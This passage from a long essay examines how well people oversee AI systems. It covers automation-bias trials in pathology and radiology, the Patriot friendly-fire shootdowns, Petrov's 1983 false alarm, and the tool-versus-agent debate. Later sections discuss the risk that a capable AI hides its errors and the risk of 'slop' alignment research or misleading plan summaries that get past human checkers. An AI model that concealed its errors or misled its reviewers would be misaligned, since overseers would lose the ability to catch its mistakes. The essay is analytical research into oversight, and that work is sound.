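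In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a trial of PulmoFoundation, a lung pathology model. It handles dozens of related tasks, so it is broader than a mammogram program, but its makers built it for lung tissue and tested it on each task. Four senior and four junior pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without its help, with a four-week break between the two rounds. They were right 91.7% of the time with AI and 83.2% without it, and their median time per case was 76 seconds with AI and 95 seconds without it.

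The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%), presumably 15 cases that all eight pathologists saw. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 readings, catching about 22% of the AI's errors, and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also got the case wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without AI and adopted its wrong answer. Only these 12, or 0.2% of all AI-assisted readings, met the trial's strict definition of harm. In total, pathologists were right without AI and wrong with it in 32 readings, or 0.6%.

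The 0.2% is a fair measure of how much damage the wrong advice did, but a poor measure of how well the pathologists resisted it. Without AI, they had been right in at most 39 of the 120 readings. At least 12 of those correct readings, or about three in ten, became wrong after bad advice. The 0.2% is small mainly because the AI was seldom wrong and its errors fell mostly on cases that people also got wrong.

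Rejecting good advice led to many more errors than accepting bad advice. The published figures imply that pathologists made about 340 wrong diagnoses when the AI was right, compared with 94 when it was wrong. At least 19 of the 32 losses of accuracy also occurred when the AI was right, which can happen because people don't always reach the same diagnosis when they read a case twice. The AI alone was right in 97.7% of readings, so this is another example of a person with AI doing better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The four tasks in the trial were among those on which the model had done best in earlier tests, and the gap might be smaller on others.

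### Doctors with chatbots

Doctors have also failed to make full use of good advice from broad systems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to a chatbot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores for diagnostic reasoning as 76% with the chatbot and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

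*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested how a chatbot's wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

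| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These figures are averages over all six cases. If the errors did no harm on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The training didn't fully protect doctors from the wrong advice, but since all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have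 alone.

An experiment published in October comes closest to repeating the mammography experiment with a chatbot. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging cases written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The trainees rated each case and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

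Trainees in their first three years chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, a wrong estimate lowered their accuracy from 92% to 48%. Among trainees in their fourth and fifth years, accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% with a right estimate to 89.3% with a wrong one. On average, these senior trainees gave wrong estimates the lowest possible confidence rating, while the juniors still trusted them moderately.

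These results don't show that chatbots are easier to oversee, even though senior trainees resisted wrong advice here and very experienced radiologists often followed it in the earlier experiment. The trainees read descriptions of the images, so somebody had already done the hard part of finding and describing the abnormality. Many of the wrong estimates were also obvious errors, and the trainees hadn't first seen ten correct estimates in a row. They saw only a percentage and a short interpretation from the AI, which a narrow program could have produced just as well.

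### Experts at their usual work

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why some studies find automation bias and others don't. Many of the studies that found it paid online workers to do tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts but gave them unfamiliar tasks. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in the three studies where experts did something close to their usual work. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that suited them.

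Ziadeh and Knoche think the other participants may have had no reason to make an effort. It is equally plausible that they lacked the knowledge that lets an expert at a familiar task see the mistake. Which explanation is right matters for an office manager with a tax question, who has every reason to care about the answer but doesn't know the rules.

This finding favours narrow systems, because a hospital will normally give a mammogram program to people who read mammograms, whereas anyone can ask a general assistant about anything. But it is only a tendency, since the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were doing their usual kind of work, and even the most experienced misread more than half of the images when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

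Experts who resist AI advice also lose some of its benefit. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained people, including doctors. In the lung pathology trial, AI raised the accuracy of junior pathologists by 12.5 points and of senior ones by only 4.4, though the seniors may have had less to gain because they were already better. Less experienced people seem to gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice, so whether they should have an AI's help depends heavily on how often the AI is right.

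### Loss of skill

Reviewers can lose the skill that helps them catch AI's mistakes, even when the AI is narrow. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists, doctors who look inside the body with a camera, after they used AI-assisted colonoscopy. The software marks possible growths on the screen, and a doctor who gets used to the marks may search less actively. Doctors who have lost skill do worse when the software is switched off and when it misses something.

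MASAI doesn't show whether radiologists face the same problem. The trial followed the women for two years, but its main results concern their cancers, not the radiologists' ability to read mammograms without AI. The 44% cut in reading work could leave each radiologist with much less practice.

The evidence on broad systems is mostly self-reported. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. They described a loss of skills that was worst among junior recruiters. They also believed they had the final say over whom to hire, although AI was helping to write the job requirements, draw up the interview criteria and summarise the interviews. An assistant used this way supplies both the answer and the standard for judging it, which a mammogram program seldom does. The study didn't measure the recruiters' abilities, so it can't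 show how much skill they had lost.

An office manager who relies on a broad assistant may lose several skills at once by no longer practising letters, contracts and tax. A radiologist who uses a narrow program risks losing only one skill, but it is the one patients depend on. None of these studies compares the two kinds of AI.

### What the trials can't settle

The table compares the main results. Where a study reported only how often people were right, the share of wrong advice that people followed is an upper limit, because some may have made a different mistake from the AI's.

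| System | AI's error rate | Wrong advice followed | Effect on accuracy | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI, mammograms | 30%, planted | At most 80%, 75% and 55% | 60, 57 and 37 points lower than with right advice | Radiologists with little, moderate and long experience |
| Lung pathology model | 2.3%, natural | 78% | 8.5 points higher than without AI | Senior and junior pathologists |
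| MASAI screening program | –, natural | – | Sensitivity 6.7 points higher than without AI | Screening radiologists |
| Chatbot, written cases (2024) | –, natural | – | 2 points higher than without AI, could be chance | Hospital and family doctors |
| Chatbot, written cases (2025) | 50%, planted | – | 14 points lower than with unaltered advice | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training |
| Chatbot, breast cases | 50%, planted | At most 55% and 11% | 32 and 1 points lower than with right advice | Junior and senior trainees |

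The planted errors were 13 to 22 times as common as the lung pathology model's natural errors. Few doctors would keep using a system that was wrong half the time, but in an experiment of an hour or two they have little chance to learn how often it is wrong.

Planted errors also occur in different cases from real ones. The pathology model mostly failed where pathologists failed too, so its wrong advice could do little to lower their accuracy. An experimenter can attach a wrong answer to an easy case that the doctor would have got right alone. Planted errors are therefore better for measuring how strongly advice sways people, but they probably exaggerate how much harm a real system does per error.

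The effects on accuracy aren't comparable either, because some studies compared wrong advice with right advice and others compared it with no advice. Suppose junior trainees would have chosen correctly in 60% of the breast cases without AI. Right estimates would then have raised their accuracy by about 17 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 15. If half of the estimates were wrong, the AI would have made almost no difference overall, even though the table shows a 32-point gap between right and wrong estimates.

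None of these trials varied breadth alone. The narrow systems mostly worked with images and the chatbots with text, and the people, error rates and measures also differed. In one experiment, senior trainees followed at most 11% of wrong advice, while juniors may have followed up to 55%. When people using the same system differ that much, an effect of breadth would be hard to see by comparing studies.

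### A trial that would vary breadth alone

A direct test would have to show reviewers the same outputs with the same errors, and change only whether they came from a broad system or a narrow one. Suppose radiologists use AI to help them read mammograms, draft reports and answer questions about treatment guidelines. Researchers randomly give half of them a single assistant for all three tasks, and the other half a separate program for each task, presented as built only for that task. Both groups see identical advice. If the radiologists with the single assistant miss more of the errors in the mammogram ratings, breadth itself has weakened their checking.

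The trial should also vary the error rate, say either 1% or 15%, which makes four groups. A fifth group without AI would show whether the advice helped or hurt overall. Researchers could mix old mammograms with known diagnoses into the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did, and show ratings that include real mistakes by the program. They would record the detection rate, the false objections, the time spent and the harm that each missed error would have done.

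The same design could test whether uneven reliability keeps people alert if the assistant were still right on 99% of mammograms but often wrong about guidelines. The detection rate would rise if the errors about guidelines made radiologists more careful with mammograms, and stay the same if radiologists judged each task separately. The 1993 experiment with the simulated aircraft left this question open.

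Such a trial would be large but possible. Each group would need to face about 93 errors to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 50%. This would take about 620 mammograms at an error rate of 15%, or 9,300 at 1%. The real numbers would be higher because answers from the same person tend to be similar. With 50 radiologists in a group, each would read 186 mammograms at the lower error rate, which would take about an hour and a half at 30 seconds per mammogram. The researchers would want to spread the readings over weeks to give the radiologists time to form habits.

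This design would isolate the effect of breadth on attention and trust, but it would not show what happens when people ask broad systems about subjects they don't know. To measure that, researchers could give the same advice, with the same errors, to doctors inside and outside the relevant speciality.

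## When a missed error could be catastrophic

A mammogram wrongly tagged "normal" may lead to one woman's death, but an error in a system that controls weapons might kill thousands of people in an hour. The expected-harm formula, N·p·(1−q)·L, is a poor guide to such systems because L averages over losses of very different sizes, and the largest may not have happened yet.

### What an average hides

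Suppose reviewers of one system let through 100 errors a year that each cost 1 unit, and reviewers of another let through one error every ten years that costs 1,000. Both systems lose 100 units a year on average, but a firm that would go bankrupt after a single loss of 500 could survive the first system's errors and not the second's. In most years, no errors get past the second system's reviewers, so its record gives them no reason to check harder.

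An average failure rate also doesn't show whether many copies fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same program, and each copy fails on 1% of days. If the copies fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and the chance that more than 30 fail on the same day is below one in a million. If they share a flaw that the same event triggers, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but a hospital whose software has failed can usually send patients to a nearby hospital, which it can't do when every hospital's software has failed.

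It matters, too, whether people can undo the error. With an irreversible one, only a check made beforehand counts.

A system that handles enough cases will eventually make even a very unlikely error. If each case independently carries a one-in-a-million chance of an uncaught, catastrophic error, the chance of at least one such error is 0.1% over 1,000 cases and 63% over a million.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

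Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

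By most measures Patriot did well in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

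American Patriot units fired on two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), counts only 11 engagements by those units, so two of the 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The same effect makes most alarms false when real dangers are rare. A crew with a threat on its screen had far less reason to trust the classification than Patriot's overall record suggested.

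The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night when a Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading for them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer identified such missiles by very broad criteria, based on missile types used worldwide, and the descending aircraft met them. The aircraft's automatic identification signal had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the Tornado's crew couldn't see. The Patriot crew checked for the signal, got no reply and fired.

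The crew had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence says that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and belonged to a unit that had hit an Iraqi missile the day before. That success is unlikely to have made them more sceptical of the system.

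Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, Hawley reports, but operators' training and procedures never reflected this. Operators went on believing that Patriot wouldn't confuse an aircraft with a missile. They had also lost some of the skill they would have needed to disagree with its classifications. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had let operators' skill at keeping track of other aircraft weaken.

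A different failure led Patriot to shoot down the F/A-18, and it is hard to say that anyone decided to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and either didn't know or forgot that an automatic system with a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules about human control.

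Excessive trust was only one of the causes. The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, including missing communications equipment and the route the aircraft had to fly. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. A more suspicious crew would still have had one minute and very little information. But in this case, holding fire would probably have saved the aircraft, because its path was about to change and Patriot would then have reclassified it.

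### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite of Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, reported the launch of a missile from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge whether the attack was real. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalls that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that the target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks. The protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readings, but he reported a malfunction instead.

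*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the alarm to sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, producing a glare much like that of a rocket's exhaust. The internal checks didn't help because they tested whether the equipment was working, and it was. Petrov recalled that the results came back "All is correct" as the staff went through the levels one after another (The Register, 2013).

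Petrov, like the Patriot crew, had a machine that reported a threat with high confidence and instructions to rely on it. Unlike them, he had good reasons to doubt it. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning Oko's programs and had written the checking procedure himself. Oko had gone on duty only the year before, and Podvig's history of the early-warning system describes a programme plagued by satellite malfunctions and software problems. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that a dozen of the satellites had already failed. The perfect rating made Petrov suspicious because he doubted that a real target could pass every check under those conditions.

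Petrov also had evidence from outside the system. His briefings had said that an American attack would be massive, but the system reported only five missiles. Ground radars showed nothing either, though even a real attack might not have appeared on them before Petrov had to decide. He had about ten minutes, and the radars could detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact, roughly half the warning time of the satellites. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

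It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The BBC calls retaliation almost certain, but Chatham House notes that Soviet forces are believed to have planned to launch only once they were under attack, not on a warning alone. The alerts may also have gone to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov's superiors could have reached the same conclusion he did. Even so, without his report, the decision would have passed to people who knew less about Oko's faults and had less time.

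The two cases are not a fair test, because they became famous for how they ended and Petrov had several more minutes than the Patriot crew. Both systems were also narrow, so neither case compares narrow systems with broad ones. They do suggest that people need to know how a machine fails to guard against a confident false alarm, and an official reliability rating doesn't give them that knowledge. It may be harder to get with modern AI. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Petrov knew roughly what could go wrong between the sensor and the screen, while an officer reviewing a large neural network might know only its track record.

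### An experiment in nine countries

Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to get information to commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how describing an AI's reliability changes the way people treat its advice. The study involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then got a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others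 as still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

People with an AI adviser changed their answer only about 1.7 percentage points more often when told it had been tested extensively. Their knowledge of AI mattered more. The predicted rate of switching was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

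Not all of this switching was automation bias. It includes people who followed good advice, and most participants could barely do the task. In practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. Participants also weren't especially deferential. The advice was wrong about half the time, so it must have contradicted their first answers in about half of the rounds. An overall switching rate of 23% therefore means that they gave way in a little under half of the disagreements.

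Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. The cadets switched in 14% of rounds, compared with 23% for the other group. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the comparison group. The researchers see this as better-calibrated trust and think military education may be the reason. The cadets may also have differed because they were better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52%, or because they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar.

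This kind of calibrated trust is only as good as the description it is based on. In the experiment, a "well tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than an untested one, so the cadets were responding to an uninformative label. The Patriot crews likewise acted on what they had been told, which was that their system was dependable. Relying on what they were told would have been right if the people who trained them had passed on what the tests had found.

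### Does unreliability protect people?

One might draw a comforting conclusion from Patriot, which is that systems too erratic for anyone to trust can't do much damage. The argument runs:

1. A missed error can be catastrophic only if people have trusted the system with a grave decision.
2. People trust a system with grave decisions only when it has proved reliable.
3. Unreliable systems therefore don't get grave decisions, and are safer in this respect than reliable ones.

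The first premise is true if "trusted" covers indirect reliance. An officer planning an air strike might ask a general-purpose assistant to condense forty pages of intelligence. If the summary leaves out the paragraph about a school next to the target, the decision to strike has depended on the assistant, even though nobody chose to trust it with that decision.

The second premise is much weaker, because trust seems to depend on need and reputation at least as much as on reliability. The Soviet Union wanted the extra 15 minutes of warning that Oko offered, so it put the system on duty while it was still full of faults. Patriot's reputation came from an apparent success in 1991, and tests that contradicted it made little difference. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people followed an AI that was still being tested almost as often as one that had finished testing.

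People also widely use broad systems for serious work, even though they know the systems make mistakes. Lawyers have kept filing citations invented by AI years after the problem became notorious, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests. These examples show that a reputation for mistakes doesn't keep a system out of work where mistakes have serious consequences. But none of them is catastrophic, and they don't show that anyone would put a chatbot in charge of a missile battery.

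The argument is still partly right, because a spectacular failure can lead people to take away a system's authority to act. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence, and they didn't fire again in that war. But Hawley had heard of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and these had changed nothing. The restriction came only after three deaths. If the first serious failure is large enough, a correction made afterwards is not much use.

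Operators' distrust of a system can also kill people. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system. A less reliable system would have given them more reason to do so.

### The case against broad systems

The opposite argument is that breadth makes a catastrophe more likely, whatever the error rate. Patriot can shoot down the wrong aircraft, but it can't corrupt a hospital's records or shut down a power station. A general-purpose model may be used in all of these settings, sometimes without the knowledge of the people responsible for safety. The designers of a narrow system can at least ask what its worst error would be and build a safeguard against it. The Defense Science Board, for example, recommended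 safe corridors for returning aircraft. The designers of a general-purpose assistant have no comparable list of worst errors to guard against, because people use it for whatever comes up.

The danger of an AI system depends on more than how many uses it has, since a single function can be lethal. An AI that controls one missile battery may be more dangerous than one with a thousand uses in offices.

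Shared models are a stronger reason for concern. Many products run on a few underlying models, so a flaw in one model can appear in thousands of organisations on the same day, as with the 1,000 copies in the invented example. Using different models offers only partial protection. The study of more than 350 language models found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Narrow systems can have this problem too. The criteria that misclassified the Tornado came from Patriot's standard programming, so other batteries could presumably have made the same mistake. But a remedy is easier to find when the task is fixed. The year after Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that sunlight could never obscure both satellites' views of the missile fields at once. Forden and colleagues infer this from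 the satellite's position. It is hard to say what an equivalent backup would be for a general-purpose assistant.

The two historical cases are weak evidence about which kind of system is worse. Both involved narrow systems, but in 1983 and 2003 there were no capable broad systems to put in charge of anything. At present, a narrow system that controls weapons is probably the more likely cause of a very large loss through failed checking, because its job means an error could cause such a loss and its operators have only minutes to act. The danger from broad systems depends on how much people connect them to, which is growing without anyone deciding what the total should be.

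A capable system might also hide its errors, and formulas for honest mistakes don't cover that case.

### Safety research that people can't fully check

AI developers hope to have broad AI do much of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If nobody notices a mistake in that research, developers may train more powerful systems with a method they wrongly believe works, and every later system could be flawed as a result.

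Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* treats evaluation as one of the central difficulties. People can check empirical research, such as testing whether a training method reduces deception, much as they check other science, by rerunning experiments and seeing whether predictions come true. Conceptual research, such as working out whether an argument about far more capable systems holds, is harder to check because it offers little feedback and experts disagree about what good work looks like, even when people have written it. Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful because reviewers can also examine how an AI produced its work, and AI that does trustworthy empirical research could help develop better ways of checking conceptual research.

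John Wentworth took a more pessimistic view a few months earlier in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He expects the more likely disaster to come from "slop", research that looks right to the people checking it but is wrong, even though the AI didn't intend to deceive them. A developer under pressure accepts the research and goes ahead. On this view, starting with research that is easy to check doesn't help much, because the fatal mistake will be in the research that is hard to check.

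The disagreement is about whether success on checkable questions is good evidence about uncheckable ones. The findings on jagged abilities are a reason not to assume it is, since people are bad at judging a model's untested abilities from the ones they have seen. But Carlsmith's plan doesn't depend on that assumption holding everywhere. It depends on the checkable work producing better tools for checking, and people can measure whether a tool catches more errors.

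They would do this with planted errors, which again work differently for the two kinds of research. A developer can put a bug into an experiment's code and see whether reviewers find it. In a conceptual argument, the developer can plant only a fallacy that somebody has already recognised, which tests whether reviewers catch known mistakes. Patriot's operators likewise practised on threats that their trainers had thought of.

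## The debate over tool AI and general agents

Planted errors, better pay schemes and clearer permission requests are meant to improve how people check existing systems. Another approach is to build systems that people can keep checking. Supporters have proposed AI that only gives advice, AI that does one bounded job, and AI that lacks at least one of several dangerous properties. Critics doubt that any of these would keep people checking for long, because people may be unable to judge the advice and have strong reasons to stop reading it.

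### Google Maps as a model

The Singularity Institute studied the dangers of very capable AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised it for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument. His main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

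Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Programmers can build a tool whenever they can separate the calculation from the action, which Karnofsky thought was possible with nearly all the software of the time. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each instead of giving one answer.

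The distinction between tools and agents depends on whether the system or a person acts, not on how many kinds of task the system attempts. Google Maps is a narrow tool, but Karnofsky also had in mind a "tool-AGI", an artificial general intelligence that only advises. He thought it would be useful across many fields and far safer than an equally capable agent. An office assistant that only drafts letters is a tool, while a driverless taxi is an agent. Replacing agents with tools would therefore remove the burdens described earlier that come from the system acting, but not those that come from its breadth.

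Judging a tool's advice is also usually harder than the Google Maps example suggests. A driver who reaches a closed road knows at once that the route is wrong and can turn round, but a firm that follows bad tax advice may not find out until the tax office contacts it two years later.

Karnofsky expected people to give tools more freedom over time. If a tool kept proposing to collect more data, for example, its users could stop reviewing certain kinds of proposal once these clearly worked as intended. This is reasonable where failures are easy to see and do little harm. But Bainbridge's plant operators stopped monitoring equipment for the same reason, after it had worked well for years.

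### Judging what a tool displays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but a full explanation would have to cover the enormous number of positions it searched. A more capable system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell by reading it whether the protein would fold into the right shape. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, at some expense, but nobody can run a similar test on a plan for reforming a country's pensions.

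The designers could require plans to be understandable, but they would then need a way to measure how good an explanation is, and the system would search for whatever scored well. If the measure is how people react, a misleading explanation may score better than an accurate one. Yudkowsky allowed that an advisory system might turn out to be the best design, but he argued that building one safely takes much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because both systems need an accurate model of the world and of what the user wants.

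Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* focuses on the summary a tool gives its user. A very effective plan would consist of thousands of small steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or sending a certain email. Nobody could tell from the steps what the plan would do, so the user would have to rely on the tool's summary. People can't choose the best way to write summaries by comparing examples, because they don't know what the summarised plans would do. They could practise on simple problems and spot-check some of the real ones, which Armstrong considers better than nothing but a weak safeguard.

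Armstrong judges a tool only slightly safer than an agent. If a tool's plan required people to do a series of obviously terrible things, they would stop after the first few, whereas an agent would carry on. But people might still follow a plan that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

That judgement assumes a superintelligent system that chooses its plans partly by how people will respond to them. Karnofsky had denied that a tool would have any reason to do this, since it is instructed to report the result of a calculation, not to get anyone to act on it. The worry about summaries applies to today's assistants even without that assumption, since a summary that omits a contract's penalty clause misleads the manager whatever the reason for the omission.

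### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose out to agents, even if tools are safer, because agents are worth more and learn better.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes a share *h* of the total time and can't be sped up, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In a process that includes human review, that step is the review. Suppose the office assistant takes 5 minutes to prepare a payment and the manager takes 5 minutes to check it, and then a new version of the assistant works ten times as fast.

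| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time per payment with a check | 10 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Time per payment without a check | 5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Gain in speed from dropping the check | 2 times | 11 times |

When an AI system gets faster, a human check on its work takes as long as before and may catch as many errors, but the firm gives up much more speed to keep it. Gwern points out that no profitable firm could put many people into the process of high-frequency trading, where programs place orders within a fraction of a second. When something goes wrong, people struggle to find the problem before the losses mount.

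Reviewers can also start to do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the person's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, where adding a person to an AI that was better at the task made the results worse.

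According to the argument about learning, a system able to act can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human Go moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. A program trained only on human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no competent player would make them, because it has never seen such moves. Gwern concludes that a tool may be safe in that it doesn't act, yet very unsafe as soon as someone uses it outside its routine.

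This supports letting systems act while they learn, but it doesn't show that they must act unsupervised when people use them. A Go program that learned by playing millions of games can still just suggest moves to a person. Some of the advantage carries over into use, since an assistant that can search the tax authority's website will answer tax questions better than one that can't. But looking things up is much less risky than paying invoices, and a firm can allow only the lookups.

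The economic argument is harder to answer, and experience with coding agents supports it. Developers had a working system of approvals, found it slow, and increasingly switched it off. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

Gwern also argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. This complacency weakens the case for tool AI, because a tool is safer than an agent only when a person decides what to do. If the manager approves every payment without reading it, the assistant is in effect an agent that acts after a short delay.

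The experiments on complacency only partly support this. People whose automation failed at a steady rate became inattentive even when it failed often, so reviewers can stop paying attention to unreliable tools too. Even when people have stopped checking a tool's output, the tool has one advantage over an agent because the approval step still exists. The firm can plant errors in the queue, hire a second reader or start checking again after a bad month, without rebuilding anything.

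Even Google Maps may not be a pure tool. Gwern notes that its suggestions change the traffic because so many drivers follow them, and that Google surely tests variations to see which ones get people to use it more. Drivers can judge their own routes, but none of them reviews the combined effect of millions of routes, which can include jams on previously quiet streets.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be a single general agent. Companies already sold AI as separate services, such as translation, image recognition and search. Drexler expected these services to expand until they covered nearly everything people want done, including the development of new services. Together they would then provide general AI, though each would do a bounded job.

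Translation is the main example. The system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it uses this knowledge only to translate. Drexler distinguishes how much a system knows from how much it does, and would limit only the second. Developers can also test a stable product with a specific purpose extensively before release, and can combine reports from every copy in use. The combined reports would help the radiologists described earlier, who seldom see a wrong "normal" tag.

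Drexler published the report a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Critics have since objected that the report does not account for what such models changed. It suggested that developers would train a separate system for each task, which is wasteful when one general model can be adapted to many tasks at little extra cost. In one hypothetical example, training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, while training a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. Ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion with separate systems, but $1.009 trillion with a shared model. Services built on the shared model would also inherit any flaws in it.

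In 2023 Drexler conceded that language models had shown one general technology could provide many services, and that general agents might be easier to build than the report had supposed. Drexler thought somebody would probably build such agents, but still saw no good reason to. But developers were also adapting general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, so generality was making it easier to specialise. On this view, bounded services still exist, but as restricted uses of a broad system.

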